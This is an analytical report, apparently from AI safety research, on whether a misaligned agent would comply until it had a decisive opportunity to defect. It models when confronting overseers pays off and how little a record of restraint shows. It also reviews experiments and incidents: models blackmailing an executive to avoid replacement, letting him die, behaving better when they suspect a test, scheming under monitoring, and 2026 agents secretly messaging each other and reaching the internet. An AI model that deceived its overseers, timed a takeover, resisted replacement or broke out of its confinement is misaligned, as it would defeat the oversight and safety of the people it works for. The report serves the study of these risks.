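In the preprint's main example, the discount factor is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step. Compliance is worth 50.25 steps of reward and permanent safety from shutdown is worth 99, so the agent should confront its overseers if it would lose less than about 48.75 steps of reward by doing so. A less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown per step, would give up no more than 3.74 steps of reward to do so.

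Saklakov compares only two options, confronting at once and never confronting, which is enough within the model. An agent that complies for one more step and then confronts can expect $r + \gamma(1-q)V_{\text{confront}}$. This is better than confronting now only if $V_{\text{confront}}$ is less than $V_{\text{comply}}$, and in that case never confronting is best. Because success is certain at every step and neither the cost nor the chance of shutdown changes, the agent faces the same choice tomorrow as today, and delaying only adds a risk of shutdown. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the agent became more capable over time.

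A small change to the example makes this agent wait. Suppose confrontation carries no upfront penalty, but its chance of success is only 10 percent now and will be 90 percent in ten steps. As before, the overseers shut the agent down if it fails. With the main example's other numbers unchanged, trying now is worth 9.9 and permanent compliance is still worth 50.25. Complying for ten steps and then trying is worth about 82, even after allowing for the chance that the overseers shut the agent down in the meantime, so the agent complies until then and defects.

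The same change weakens the preprint's claim that a sufficiently far-sighted agent would take over "given the slightest opportunity". The claim is true if "slightest" means a small gain from an attempt that is certain to succeed. But it fails in this example if "slightest" means a small chance of success, because an agent choosing between an attempt now and permanent compliance would need about a 51 percent chance of succeeding.

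Saklakov also finds that if the agent loses nothing by confronting its overseers, and both sides know it, peaceful coexistence is unstable because the overseers will shut the agent down first. An agent that expects this has even more reason to act early. But both results require the overseers to know the agent's incentives, which a waiting defector tries to hide. Economists have studied what happens when one side is unsure of the other's motives.

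### How selfish players imitate cooperative ones

The best-known treatment is by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, who in 1982 tried to explain why people cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

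If the players know which round is the last, standard theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Both defect in the last round because there is no later round in which they could be punished for it. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

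Kreps and his colleagues showed that the argument can fail if one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is a true reciprocator, someone who cooperates as long as their partner does, even when there is nothing to gain. A selfish player then has a reason to imitate a reciprocator, because defecting early would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation in later rounds. So they may cooperate until almost the end.

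In a version where one player moves first and the other replies, each player might get 22 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 33 and the other gets 10. A selfish second mover will defect in the last round because there are no later rounds in which it could lose points for doing so. It will get 33 points there if the first mover cooperates and 15 if the first mover defects. In the second-to-last round, it can gain 11 points by defecting after the first mover cooperates, but the first mover will then probably defect in the last round, so the second mover will lose 18 points there. Imitating a cooperative player is the better choice if it gives the second mover at least a 61 percent chance of cooperation in the last round.

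The first mover can work this out too. In the last round, cooperating gains 7 points if the second mover is a true reciprocator and loses 5 if they are selfish, so it makes sense only if the first mover puts the chance of a reciprocator above 42 percent. A smaller chance can be enough in earlier rounds, because a selfish second mover also has a reason to cooperate then. An overseer that extends an agent's permissions step by step is in a similar position to the first mover. Early on, it can get good behavior whether the agent's aims are good or bad.

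Several experiments have tested these ideas on people. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reported a new one with students at New York University. The students played games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either fairly attractive or risky. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner, and always knew which round was the last.

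In the eight-round games with attractive payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to almost 90 percent as the students gained experience. Last-round cooperation was infrequent in every version of the experiment, especially after the first ten games. Most students gradually settled on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, cooperating with a cooperative partner up to a chosen round and defecting from then on. In the same eight-round games, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. This makes sense, because the best reply to someone who will defect in round seven is to defect in round six.

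People seem to have cooperated more in longer games because they stood to gain more by cooperating, compared with what they risked, and not simply because they found it harder to reason backwards from the end. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperation was about equally worthwhile in the long game with risky payoffs and the short game with attractive ones. First-round cooperation was similar in both, mostly between 40 and 60 percent.

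These results don't show why people defected at the end. Some may have planned it all along, while others may have been willing to cooperate but expected their partners to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to tell these apart in an experiment with 180 participants at Tilburg University, using the payoffs in the example above. After each round, the game had a 60 percent chance of continuing. In the main version, which had 30 pairs, second movers decided in advance what they would do if the round turned out to be the last and if it didn't. They gave separate answers for a first mover who cooperated and one who defected, so they didn't have to guess what their partner would do.

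Forty-four percent of second movers' strategies were to always defect, 33 percent were to return cooperation only if the game was going to continue, and 6 percent were to return it in the last round as well. First and second movers together cooperated 48 percent of the time when the game was going to continue and 15 percent of the time when it wasn't. Reuben and Suetens calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that if more than 2.8 percent of first movers are true reciprocators, a selfish second mover does better by imitating a reciprocator than by always defecting.

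A 1993 experiment by Andreoni and Miller, which Embrey and colleagues also reanalysed, tested the theory of Kreps and his colleagues more directly. In one version, participants had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that began by cooperating and then copied its partner's previous move. They cooperated more than participants who almost always faced another person. The theory predicts this because a good reputation is more valuable when there is a greater chance of meeting a partner who reciprocates.

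Other evidence fits the theory less well. Embrey and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Cox and others in which first movers saw how their partners had behaved in an earlier game. This should have left less doubt for a selfish player to exploit, but cooperation went up. They also describe a 2017 study by Mao and others in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40 percent of them consistently refused to defect first, even when this cost them a good deal of money, so not everyone who cooperates early is waiting for the last round to defect.

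The experiments show that waiting doesn't require unusual intelligence or malice, since ordinary students learn to do it within an hour or two. The experiments can't show how common waiting would be among AI agents. The participants played for small sums under rules that allowed them to defect, and they knew exactly when they had nothing more to lose, whereas an agent would have to work that out for itself.

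### What the argument assumes

The case for expecting an agent with bad aims to wait before defecting depends on three assumptions about the agent. If one of them is false, the agent is less likely to wait, but it isn't necessarily safe.

Waiting makes sense only if the agent will still want the same thing when the better chance arrives. Developers regularly retrain and retire their models, and an agent that expects retraining to change its aims should count that as a loss, just as it would count being replaced. Language models also typically begin each conversation without memory of the last, so it is unclear how one would keep to a plan for months. If this objection is right, $s$ is low for most current agents, and those with bad aims should be failing visibly.

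The usual reply is that an agent might care about an outcome in the world rather than about its own survival. If it expects its successor to share its aim, it can leave the attempt to that successor, and $s$ becomes the probability that the aim is passed on. This is much harder for the agent, because it has to predict how its developer will train a system that doesn't yet exist. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, doubts that one generation of models would hold back for the sake of a later one. This objection is discussed in a later section.

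The agent also needs a long horizon. If it values success next period at a fraction $\gamma$ of success today, it waits only when $\gamma \cdot s \cdot p_2$ exceeds $p_1$. If its chance of success is 0.1 now and 0.9 later, an agent with $\gamma = 0.1$ will try now, even if it is certain to survive. Saklakov's short-sighted agent is less inclined to confront its overseers than the patient one. With a discount factor of 0.5 and an even chance of shutdown at every step, it complies even when confrontation carries no penalty. Compliance is worth 1.33 to it and confrontation only 1, because confrontation gives up a reward today to secure future rewards that it heavily discounts.

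Developers might therefore try to build agents that care only about the task in front of them. Saklakov worries that such agents could be ineffective at long tasks, which many customers will want done. But an agent could carry out a long project without caring what happens after it ends, just as a contractor can spend a year on a building and have no interest in who owns it afterwards. Whether training can reliably produce such agents is an open question. A short-sighted agent would have no reason to save its defections for later, though it could still defect whenever doing so helped with its current task.

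Finally, the agent has to judge its odds reasonably well. It can't practise a takeover without risking discovery, so its estimate of $p_1$ may be far off. An overconfident agent would act too early and probably fail. If many agents made independent estimates, the ones that most overrated their chances would tend to act first, which would give overseers some warning. But copies of a single model are likely to make the same mistakes, so running many copies may provide little more warning than running one.

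*Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting* (McDonald, 1998) examines how much firms lose by using rough investment rules instead of the exact formula. In one case, the best policy is again to invest when a project is worth twice its cost, but any target between 1.52 and 2.92 times the cost keeps at least 90 percent of the option's value. The worst choice is to invest as soon as the project breaks even, and waiting too long usually loses less value than acting too soon. If this carries over to agents, one with only a vague idea of its chances should lean towards waiting. The two-step model also supports this when the odds are likely to improve a lot. An agent with a true chance of success of 0.1 now and 0.9 later, and an 80 percent chance of lasting until then, would try now only if it believed its current chance was above 0.72.

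However, McDonald's result depends on how the project's value moves over time, and he notes that the safe range would be narrower if the value tended to return to a normal level. An agent's prospects may not improve at all. Overseers can also improve, and if their defences improve faster than the agent does, $p_2$ will be lower than $p_1$. An agent that expected this would have no reason to wait. It would either try now, despite poor odds, or decide that compliance was worth more than the attempt.

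## What restraint in correctable settings can show

An overseer who has watched an agent comply for a year still can't tell from the record alone whether the agent is loyal or waiting for a decisive opportunity. The record should be more reassuring if unsafe agents often give themselves away early. Irreversibility by itself supports the claim that a mistake about a decisive opportunity would be worse, but not the claim that the evidence about such an opportunity is weaker. Discussions of the subject often conflate the two claims.

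### Higher stakes and weaker evidence

Call an agent unsafe if it would defect when it had a decisive opportunity, and let $u$ be the probability that a particular agent is unsafe. Suppose that granting the agent some authority brings a gain of $G$ if it is safe and a loss of $L$ if it is not. The overseer should grant the authority only if $(1-u)G$ is greater than $uL$, which means

$$u < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

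Irreversibility makes $L$ larger, because nobody can cut the loss short. Evidence about the agent changes $u$. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 80, the overseer can grant the authority if $u$ is below about 11 percent. With a loss of 8,000, $u$ has to be below about 0.12 percent. An agent with a 1 percent chance of being unsafe meets the first standard but not the second, even though the evidence about it hasn't changed. The larger loss means the decision requires stronger evidence. The overseer may well complain that the evidence is too weak, which is probably how the two claims come to be confused.

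Evidence can also be poor when nothing irreversible is at stake. A shop could easily recover from a cashier's thefts, but if the cashier steals only when the security camera is off, the footage will show none of them.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* defines a "critical try" as any action that relies on an assumption and would lead to a critical failure if that assumption were false. People face critical tries every day. Carlsmith's examples, the water bottle and the experiment near a supervolcano, are both reasonable risks to take.

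The reasons for confidence differ from case to case. With the water, confidence comes from the enormous number of similar bottles that other people have drunk without harm. The experiment is new and has no such record, so confidence has to come from knowing what it takes to set off an eruption. With the friend who has never had the chance to kill Carlsmith, it comes from knowing the friend.

All three kinds of evidence are harder to get for an AI agent. Nobody has a collection of agents that had decisive opportunities and declined them, so nothing corresponds to the other bottles. Researchers can't yet explain a large language model's behaviour from its internal workings the way a geologist can explain an eruption. Carlsmith also lists the possibility that an AI is actively working to mislead the people testing it, a problem that doesn't arise with volcanoes. These are good reasons to think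 the evidence about agents is weak, and they would apply equally if every mistake were repairable.

Carlsmith adds that a course of action can be objectively safe even if it is subjectively risky. A developer might build an agent that would never misuse a decisive opportunity but have no way of knowing this. The developer would then be taking an unjustified risk, even though the agent was safe.

### How much restraint should change the estimate

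The early-defection rate, $d$, is the probability that an unsafe agent shows itself in correctable settings before it has a decisive opportunity. If safe agents never defect, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent is unsafe after the overseer has seen only restraint:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{restraint}) = \frac{u(1-d)}{1-ud}.$$

Suppose that 100 agents out of 1,000 are unsafe. If $d$ is 0.5, 50 of them show themselves and the overseer withdraws them. That leaves 950 agents with clean records, of which 50 are unsafe, so observing restraint lowers the probability that an agent is unsafe from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. If $d$ is 0.9, the probability falls to 1.1 percent. If $d$ is 0, all 1,000 agents have clean records and the probability is still 10 percent.

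An unsafe agent is exposed only if it defects and the overseer notices. Carlsmith points out that an overseer may be unable to evaluate an agent that takes many complicated actions in a field the overseer doesn't understand. If half of unsafe agents defect early and the overseer notices half of those defections, $d$ is only 0.25. An apparently clean record then lowers the probability that the agent is unsafe from 10 percent to 7.7 percent.

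Watching for longer helps only if the remaining unsafe agents might still show themselves. The table compares two hypothetical cases in which 10 of every 100 agents are unsafe. In the first, all 10 are impulsive, and each has an even chance of showing itself each month. In the second, 6 are impulsive and 4 are waiting defectors, which never defect in a correctable setting.

| Months of restraint | Probability unsafe, if all 10 are impulsive | Probability unsafe, if 6 are impulsive and 4 are waiting |
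|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.3% |

With the mixed group, the probability never falls below about 4.3 percent, because even after endless restraint, 4 of the 94 remaining agents are waiting defectors. Each month of restraint is also weaker evidence than the month before. In the first month, 30 percent of the unsafe agents show themselves. In the fourth month, only about 8 percent of the remaining unsafe agents do, because most of them are waiting.

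This limits what an overseer can justify by pointing to a good record. If granting some authority to a safe agent brings a gain of 10, the original 10 percent risk is acceptable as long as the loss from an unsafe agent is below 90. Endless restraint raises that limit only to 225, so no record of restraint can justify the grant if the loss would be greater. If all the unsafe agents were impulsive, ten months of restraint would justify the grant for losses of up to about 92,000.

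An agent can also have a $d$ of 0 without hiding anything. *AI safety seems hard to measure* distinguishes two problems. Lance Armstrong, a professional cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated operation to hide his drug use, illustrates the first. King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give to people he had only known while he had power over them, illustrates the second. Similarly, an AI might be genuinely well behaved while humans are in control and behave differently once it is. Such an agent has no plan to defect, so it is not a waiting defector, but the overseer learns just as little from its restraint.

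These calculations assume that the overseer withdraws any agent that defects. In practice, a developer would probably retrain it. Suppose retraining makes 3 of the 6 impulsive agents safe and teaches the other 3 to defect only when they expect to succeed. All 100 agents now have clean records, but 7 are unsafe, a risk of 7 percent compared with 4.3 percent if the overseer had withdrawn the 6. If retraining taught all 6 to wait, the risk would return to 10 percent. How often real training teaches agents to wait is an empirical question, but because it might, an overseer has to know how an agent came by its clean record.

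### Many trials without a failure

Engineers who test a device many times without a failure often use the "rule of three" to work out how unreliable it could still be. If the chance of failure in each trial is $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

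because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1 percent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, such a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

The essay *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes a 2025 study in which leading models could read the email of an invented company. Facing shutdown, they resorted to blackmailing one of its executives. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later reduced the blackmail rate to zero across 50,000 simulations. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.006 percent, or about one in 17,000. But Anthropic warned that the fix might not work outside the scenario it had tested, and according to the essay, a 2026 follow-up with new environments confirmed this.

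The arithmetic is correct, but the limit of 0.006 percent applies only to further trials of the same kind. The rule also requires the trials to be independent. If the 50,000 simulations were slight variations on a few situations, they might count as far fewer than 50,000 independent trials.

The same limitation applies to equipment, which can't deceive anyone. A contributor to the discussion of *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* imagines engineers whose plan for a robust vehicle works as long as the vehicle stays on a dry, warm, indoor track and below 10 kilometres an hour, but would be inadequate for fast driving in cold rain. The contributor argues that engineers can extrapolate from one set of conditions to another only if they understand the system deeply enough. A longer test on the indoor track would not provide that understanding.

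For an authority whose misuse would cause a loss of 8,000, the calculation at the start of this section required a risk below about 0.12 percent. By the rule of three, about 2,400 trials without a failure would establish this. Running that many is easy because, as Carlsmith notes, developers can test an AI on a huge variety of safe inputs, and at computer speed. But the trials would have to offer decisive opportunities, or ones that the agent couldn't tell apart from them. A waiting defector that recognises the tests as correctable will pass all 2,400, just as a loyal agent will.

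Carlsmith also expects safe trials to become scarcer as AI systems become more capable, because more situations will offer them a dangerous option. An AI good enough at manipulating people might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers. Developers could then run fewer safe trials on the systems they most needed to test.

### When watching is worth the delay

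Premise 2 (an irreversible failure deprives the overseer of a chance to learn) and premise 4 (restraint teaches the overseer little) can both be true, but the first is a reason for the overseer to wait and the second is a reason not to.

In the earlier example, nobody could revoke the agent's authority. Granting it at once brought an immediate gain of 1, then a later gain of 10 if the agent was safe or a loss of 80 if it was unsafe. With a 10 percent chance that the agent was unsafe, the expected value of doing so was 2. The quasi-option value was 8 because waiting revealed whether the agent was safe.

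Suppose instead that an unsafe agent shows itself during the wait with probability $d$. The overseer withholds the authority from an agent that has shown itself and grants it to one that has not. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1(1-d) \times 80 = 1 + 8d.$$

Waiting without learning anything is worth 1, so quasi-option value is $8d$. Waiting is better than granting the authority now only if $1 + 8d > 2$, which requires $d > 1/8$.

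When $d$ is 0, the overseer learns nothing by waiting and should grant the authority immediately, as in the earlier case. An overseer who believes that restraint teaches nothing therefore can't justify a delay by the need to watch the agent for longer. It would need another reason, such as a much larger possible loss, or information from a source other than the agent's behaviour.

The next table repeats the calculation for a loss of 200. With that loss, granting the authority now is worth −10. If the wait doesn't reassure the overseer enough, the overseer can refuse, which is worth 0.

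| Early-defection rate $d$ | Value of waiting, if the loss is 80 | Value of waiting, if the loss is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |

With the larger loss, the overseer should refuse to grant the authority now whatever $d$ is. But waiting has no value unless $d$ is above 0.55. At a $d$ of 0.5, restraint still lowers the probability that the agent is unsafe to 5.3 percent. The overseer would grant the authority only if that probability were below 4.8 percent, so it refuses whether or not the agent defects.

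An overseer who refuses for this reason should say so. Promising to decide after another year of good behaviour suggests that a good year would change the decision. If $d$ is low and the possible loss is large, it would not, and an honest overseer would refuse until a better kind of evidence is available.

When some unsafe agents are impulsive, a short trial may still be worthwhile. In the mixed group of 6 impulsive and 4 waiting agents in every 100, with a loss of 80, the first month of watching avoids an expected loss of 2.4, the second 1.2 and the third 0.6. If each month of delay causes a loss of 1, the overseer should watch for two months and then grant the authority, because a third month would lose more than it saved.

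### When the agent controls the information

In the economists' models of wild land, information about the land arrives by itself. A valuable plant, for example, is no harder to find because a planner is looking for it. An AI agent, however, can respond to the overseer's plan. If it knows that the trial will last two months, it only has to behave well for that long to pass.

This can make the trial lose more than it saves. In the example above, two months of watching would normally expose 4.5 of the 6 impulsive agents and avoid an expected loss of 3.6, while the trial itself causes a loss of 2. If half of the impulsive agents can hold out for two months once they know the date, the trial exposes only 2.25 of them and avoids an expected loss of only 1.8. The early-defection rate therefore depends partly on how the overseer runs the trial, so an overseer who estimates it from one trial can't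 assume that it will stay the same in the next.

Economists have extended the theory to settings with several decision-makers, though not quite to the question considered here. *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions* (Fujii and Ishikawa, 2012) models two players who decide separately whether to make an irreversible investment. A follow-up, *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions* (Fujii and Ishikawa, 2011), gives the payoffs in full; it appeared as a working paper before the original's journal version. The prospect of information can make both players worse off, whereas it can never harm a single decision-maker.

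In a simple example based on the working paper's payoffs, two firms can develop a forest now or later. Developing now brings 2 in total. In the later period, the expected benefit from the good outcome is 6 and the expected loss from the bad one is 1. If one firm goes first and the other follows, the first gets only a quarter of what the forest yields later.

If the firms expect no information, one develops immediately and the other follows. They get 3.25 and 3.75, or 7 in total. If they expect to find out later whether the outcome is good, each prefers to wait, because a firm that waits can stay out if the news is bad, leaving the first to bear the whole loss. Both therefore wait and get 3 each. Their total is 6, which is 1 less than they would get without the information, even though it is accurate and free.

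Fujii and Ishikawa redefine quasi-option value in such settings as the change in the payment needed to persuade a player to develop now, because they conclude that it is no longer simply the value of information to someone who has decided to wait. They also find that a regulator may be unable to use the option to delay when the players decide for themselves. If competing AI developers each decide how much authority to give their own agents, one developer's patience may not keep the decision open for the others.

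In both papers, however, the players choose only when to develop. They can't affect the content of the information, and the regulator always learns the true state of the forest. The models therefore don't cover an agent that conceals its type, which is the case that matters for restraint. The reputation games in the previous section come closer, because in them a selfish player misleads others by cooperating.

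### Naming what changes

Someone who accepts all of this could still ask why a decisive opportunity should differ from the thousands of other new situations that AI systems deal with. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pressed this point in an exchange with Yudkowsky. He says that if a safety method has to work under some condition X but people can test it only without X, that isn't a strong reason to expect it to fail. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thinks anyone who expects a failure has to explain what about X would cause it.

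Shlegeris thinks there is an answer when X is the ability to take over. An AI working against its overseers would behave so that they notice a problem only if its attempt is going to fail. He therefore agrees that it would be foolish to trust AIs with more power just because they did nothing wrong with less. But if the AIs are not working against their overseers, he sees much less reason to expect trouble when they gain that power. He aims to make sure they are not, so that giving them more power becomes an ordinary step.

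In this report's terms, Shlegeris accepts that restraint is weak evidence when the agent may be a waiting defector, but denies that it is weak for every agent. This seems right about deception, but it leaves out the agent in the King Lear problem, which does not work against anyone until it has power. Evidence that this agent is not deceiving anyone would not be enough to rule it out, because the overseer would need to know how power affects an AI's conduct.

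Yudkowsky responds with a longer list of what might change, including AIs becoming smarter than any one person and then smarter than humanity, models that earlier models have written, and options that no AI had during training. He imagines two dozen things changing at once, where people have seen early signs of 12, have thought of and tested for another 6, and did not foresee the last 6. If a third of the safety methods then fail, he says, everyone dies.

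The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on how the methods are combined. Suppose three methods each have an independent one in three chance of failing. If all three have to work, the chance of success is about 30 percent. If any one of them is enough, as when any of several monitors can trigger a shutdown, it is about 96 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since an agent that learns to deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others in the same way. Shlegeris also doubts that so many things would change together, because machine learning doesn't usually produce many large jumps at once.

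Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects to a different step. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accuses Yudkowsky of moving between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He expects trial and error to provide a lot of feedback about which methods work. The accusation is a little unfair to *AGI ruin*, which concedes that weaker systems will provide plenty of information, but it applies to anyone who treats the lack of a second try as proof that people can't learn about alignment before the first.

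Christiano's point also shows how learning can help even if $d$ is 0. A record of restraint is evidence about one agent or model, while experiments on training methods can change the proportion of agents that are unsafe. If better methods reduced that proportion from 10 percent to 1 percent, an overseer with a possible gain of 10 could accept a possible loss of up to 990 without having watched the agent. In the mixed group, endless watching raised the limit only to 225.

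The experiments would have to measure more than how well agents behave in correctable settings, because developers can't use that behavior alone to tell a training method that makes agents safe from one that teaches them to wait for a decisive opportunity. Christiano warns that researchers in other fields tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving, while nobody has made sure that alignment can be solved.

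Trial and error also requires the overseer to know which trials are correctable. Carlsmith notes that people may not know when a first critical try is taking place. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about the difficulty of getting superintelligent AI right the first time, gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander. Its designers had made it possible to send corrections from Earth, but engineers lost contact with it. They tried to work out where its antenna was pointing, but they never reached it again, so they couldn't deliver a correction even though they still knew how to write one.

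## How agents have behaved when they had real access

No experiment has measured the early-defection rate $d$, but researchers can change what a model has reason to believe about its situation and see whether it behaves differently. There are also records of real misconduct. In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked companies and people who had nothing to do with their tasks.

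### When a model thinks the situation is real

The blackmail tests in the previous section come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval, and none was told to threaten anyone. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was about to abandon.

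Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When Anthropic removed the conflict of goals and left only the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 still did it 86 percent of the time, but GPT-4.1 stopped completely. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. A tester who had tried GPT-4.1 only with the threat of replacement would have seen no blackmail and missed that it blackmailed the executive in 80 percent of runs when there was also a conflict of goals.

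Anthropic then told Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before acting. In 107 of 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of them. In 324 runs, it wrote that it was in an evaluation, and the rate fell to 6.5 percent. In the other 69, it gave no clear answer. Pooling the 431 runs with a clear answer gives a blackmail rate of about 19 percent, roughly a third of the rate in the runs that the model called real.

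This is the most direct evidence that a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, but the comparison has weaknesses. The model formed its own belief during the run about whether the scenario was real, instead of being assigned one by Anthropic, so whatever led it to write "real" may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic warns that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, may not reflect what produces its behaviour. The scenario also left the model almost no way to protect its goals except blackmail, and Anthropic had adjusted it repeatedly to make its own models misbehave. The absolute rates are therefore weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work.

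A model that misbehaves in 6.5 percent of runs even after deciding that it is in a test has more than a 96 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in 50 independent runs. Repeated testing would expose such a model, but not one that recognised the test and waited to defect.

To find out whether a model's belief that it is being tested changes its conduct, researchers have to alter that belief. Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this in September 2025. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen's team inserted passages about being evaluated into the models' chains of thought, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' awareness of being tested. Conduct changed there too, but the size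 and direction of the change depended on the model.

Later results don't all agree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies from 2026. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight reasoning models wrote about a possible test, this had little causal effect on how they behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that doing so made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In another experiment, models trained on documents describing how evaluations are designed scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. A model may therefore recognise a test even if its chain of thought never mentions one.

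High stakes can make a model suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a paper on testing methods from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that many of the dangers testers care about arise only in tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life. A well-informed model could reasonably guess from the task alone that someone was testing it. A decisive opportunity is the extreme case. No agent is known to have had one, so any agent that seemed to have one today should suspect a trick.

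This makes such tests hard to interpret, but it would also be a problem for an agent waiting for a chance to defect. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 0.9 chance of success if an opportunity is real, and a 0.5 chance that the opportunity is a test that would expose it. Its overall chance of success is then 0.45. An overseer who runs realistic tests can therefore make waiting less attractive, even if the agent passes all of them.

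### Monitoring, odds of success and reversibility

Experiments have trouble separating the effects of monitoring a model from the effects of testing it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, can strengthen a tendency to behave differently under oversight. Before that training, the model raised the possibility of a test in 25 percent of monitored episodes of a sales task and in 10 percent of unmonitored ones, so an apparent response to monitoring in that task could partly be a response to a suspected test. In a programming task the figures were almost equal, at 16 and 17 percent, so the problem doesn't affect every experiment.

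Monitoring doesn't always improve behaviour either. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested five models for scheming, in which a model appears to comply while covertly pursuing another goal. Monitoring only the models' actions sometimes increased scheming among the closed models, whose developers don't publish their weights. Giving a model a long-term goal made the biggest difference for all five. This is what we would expect from the timing model in an earlier section, because an agent with no long-term goal has little to wait or plan for.

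Models also schemed more when they were given hints about how to succeed. Qwen models schemed in nearly every run after light hints, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similarly high rates. One explanation is that models act on a conflicting goal once they see a workable way to do it. Another is that models take a hint as a sign of what the experimenter wants, and the scheming rates alone can't rule this out.

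*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer to the repeated games that economists have run with students. Several agents drew on a shared resource for 12 rounds. When they had equal power, none took more than its sustainable share. When one agent acted as boss, workers running on GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not take more than their share until the final round, while those on the weaker o4-mini did so almost immediately. A supervisor who watched only the first 11 rounds would have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger ones. But each result is an average of only five simulations, and in other versions of the game some strong models also took more than their share early.

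In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played rival states. In every game where the balance of power was shifting, they reasoned that the opportunity might not come again, and the aggressors escalated faster. This fits McDonald and Siegel's rule for opportunities that may disappear. However, the models had been explicitly told in the scenario that the chance might not return, and a model playing a hostile state isn't defying anyone who employs it.

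Very few experiments vary whether an act can be undone. Anthropic's study allows a rough comparison between blackmail and a second scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Of the ten models in that test, seven let the executive die less often than they had blackmailed him. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 79 percent to 22 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65 percent to zero. The other three let him die more often than they had blackmailed him. Two of those increases were small enough to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 79 percent to 94 percent. Reversibility may not explain these differences, because death is much worse than blackmail as well as more final, and Anthropic describes the scenario as extremely contrived.

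*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) isolates the effect of reversibility better. It tests whether agents check before acting on a user's request when they have seen only some of the relevant records. The researchers repeated some of the tests with 13 agents, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one setting, four agents went ahead more often when they could undo the action, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another setting, three agents did, by 29 to 38 points. So some agents are more careful with actions they can't undo.

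That is mildly reassuring, but even the careful behaviour had gaps. In one setting, when Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it told the user about a second matching record only afterwards in 63 percent of runs.

These agents also had no motive to harm the user. A careful agent hesitates before an irreversible step because it might be wrong, whereas an agent waiting for a chance to defect would want to take that step because nobody could undo it. None of these experiments gives a model a motive to defect and then varies only whether its overseer could recover from the defection.

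### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 started in training, two months before anyone outside OpenAI noticed. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, many of them without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May one of them left a note for the others in a software service they all used, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed, but the people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

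They removed exposed credentials, blocked one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

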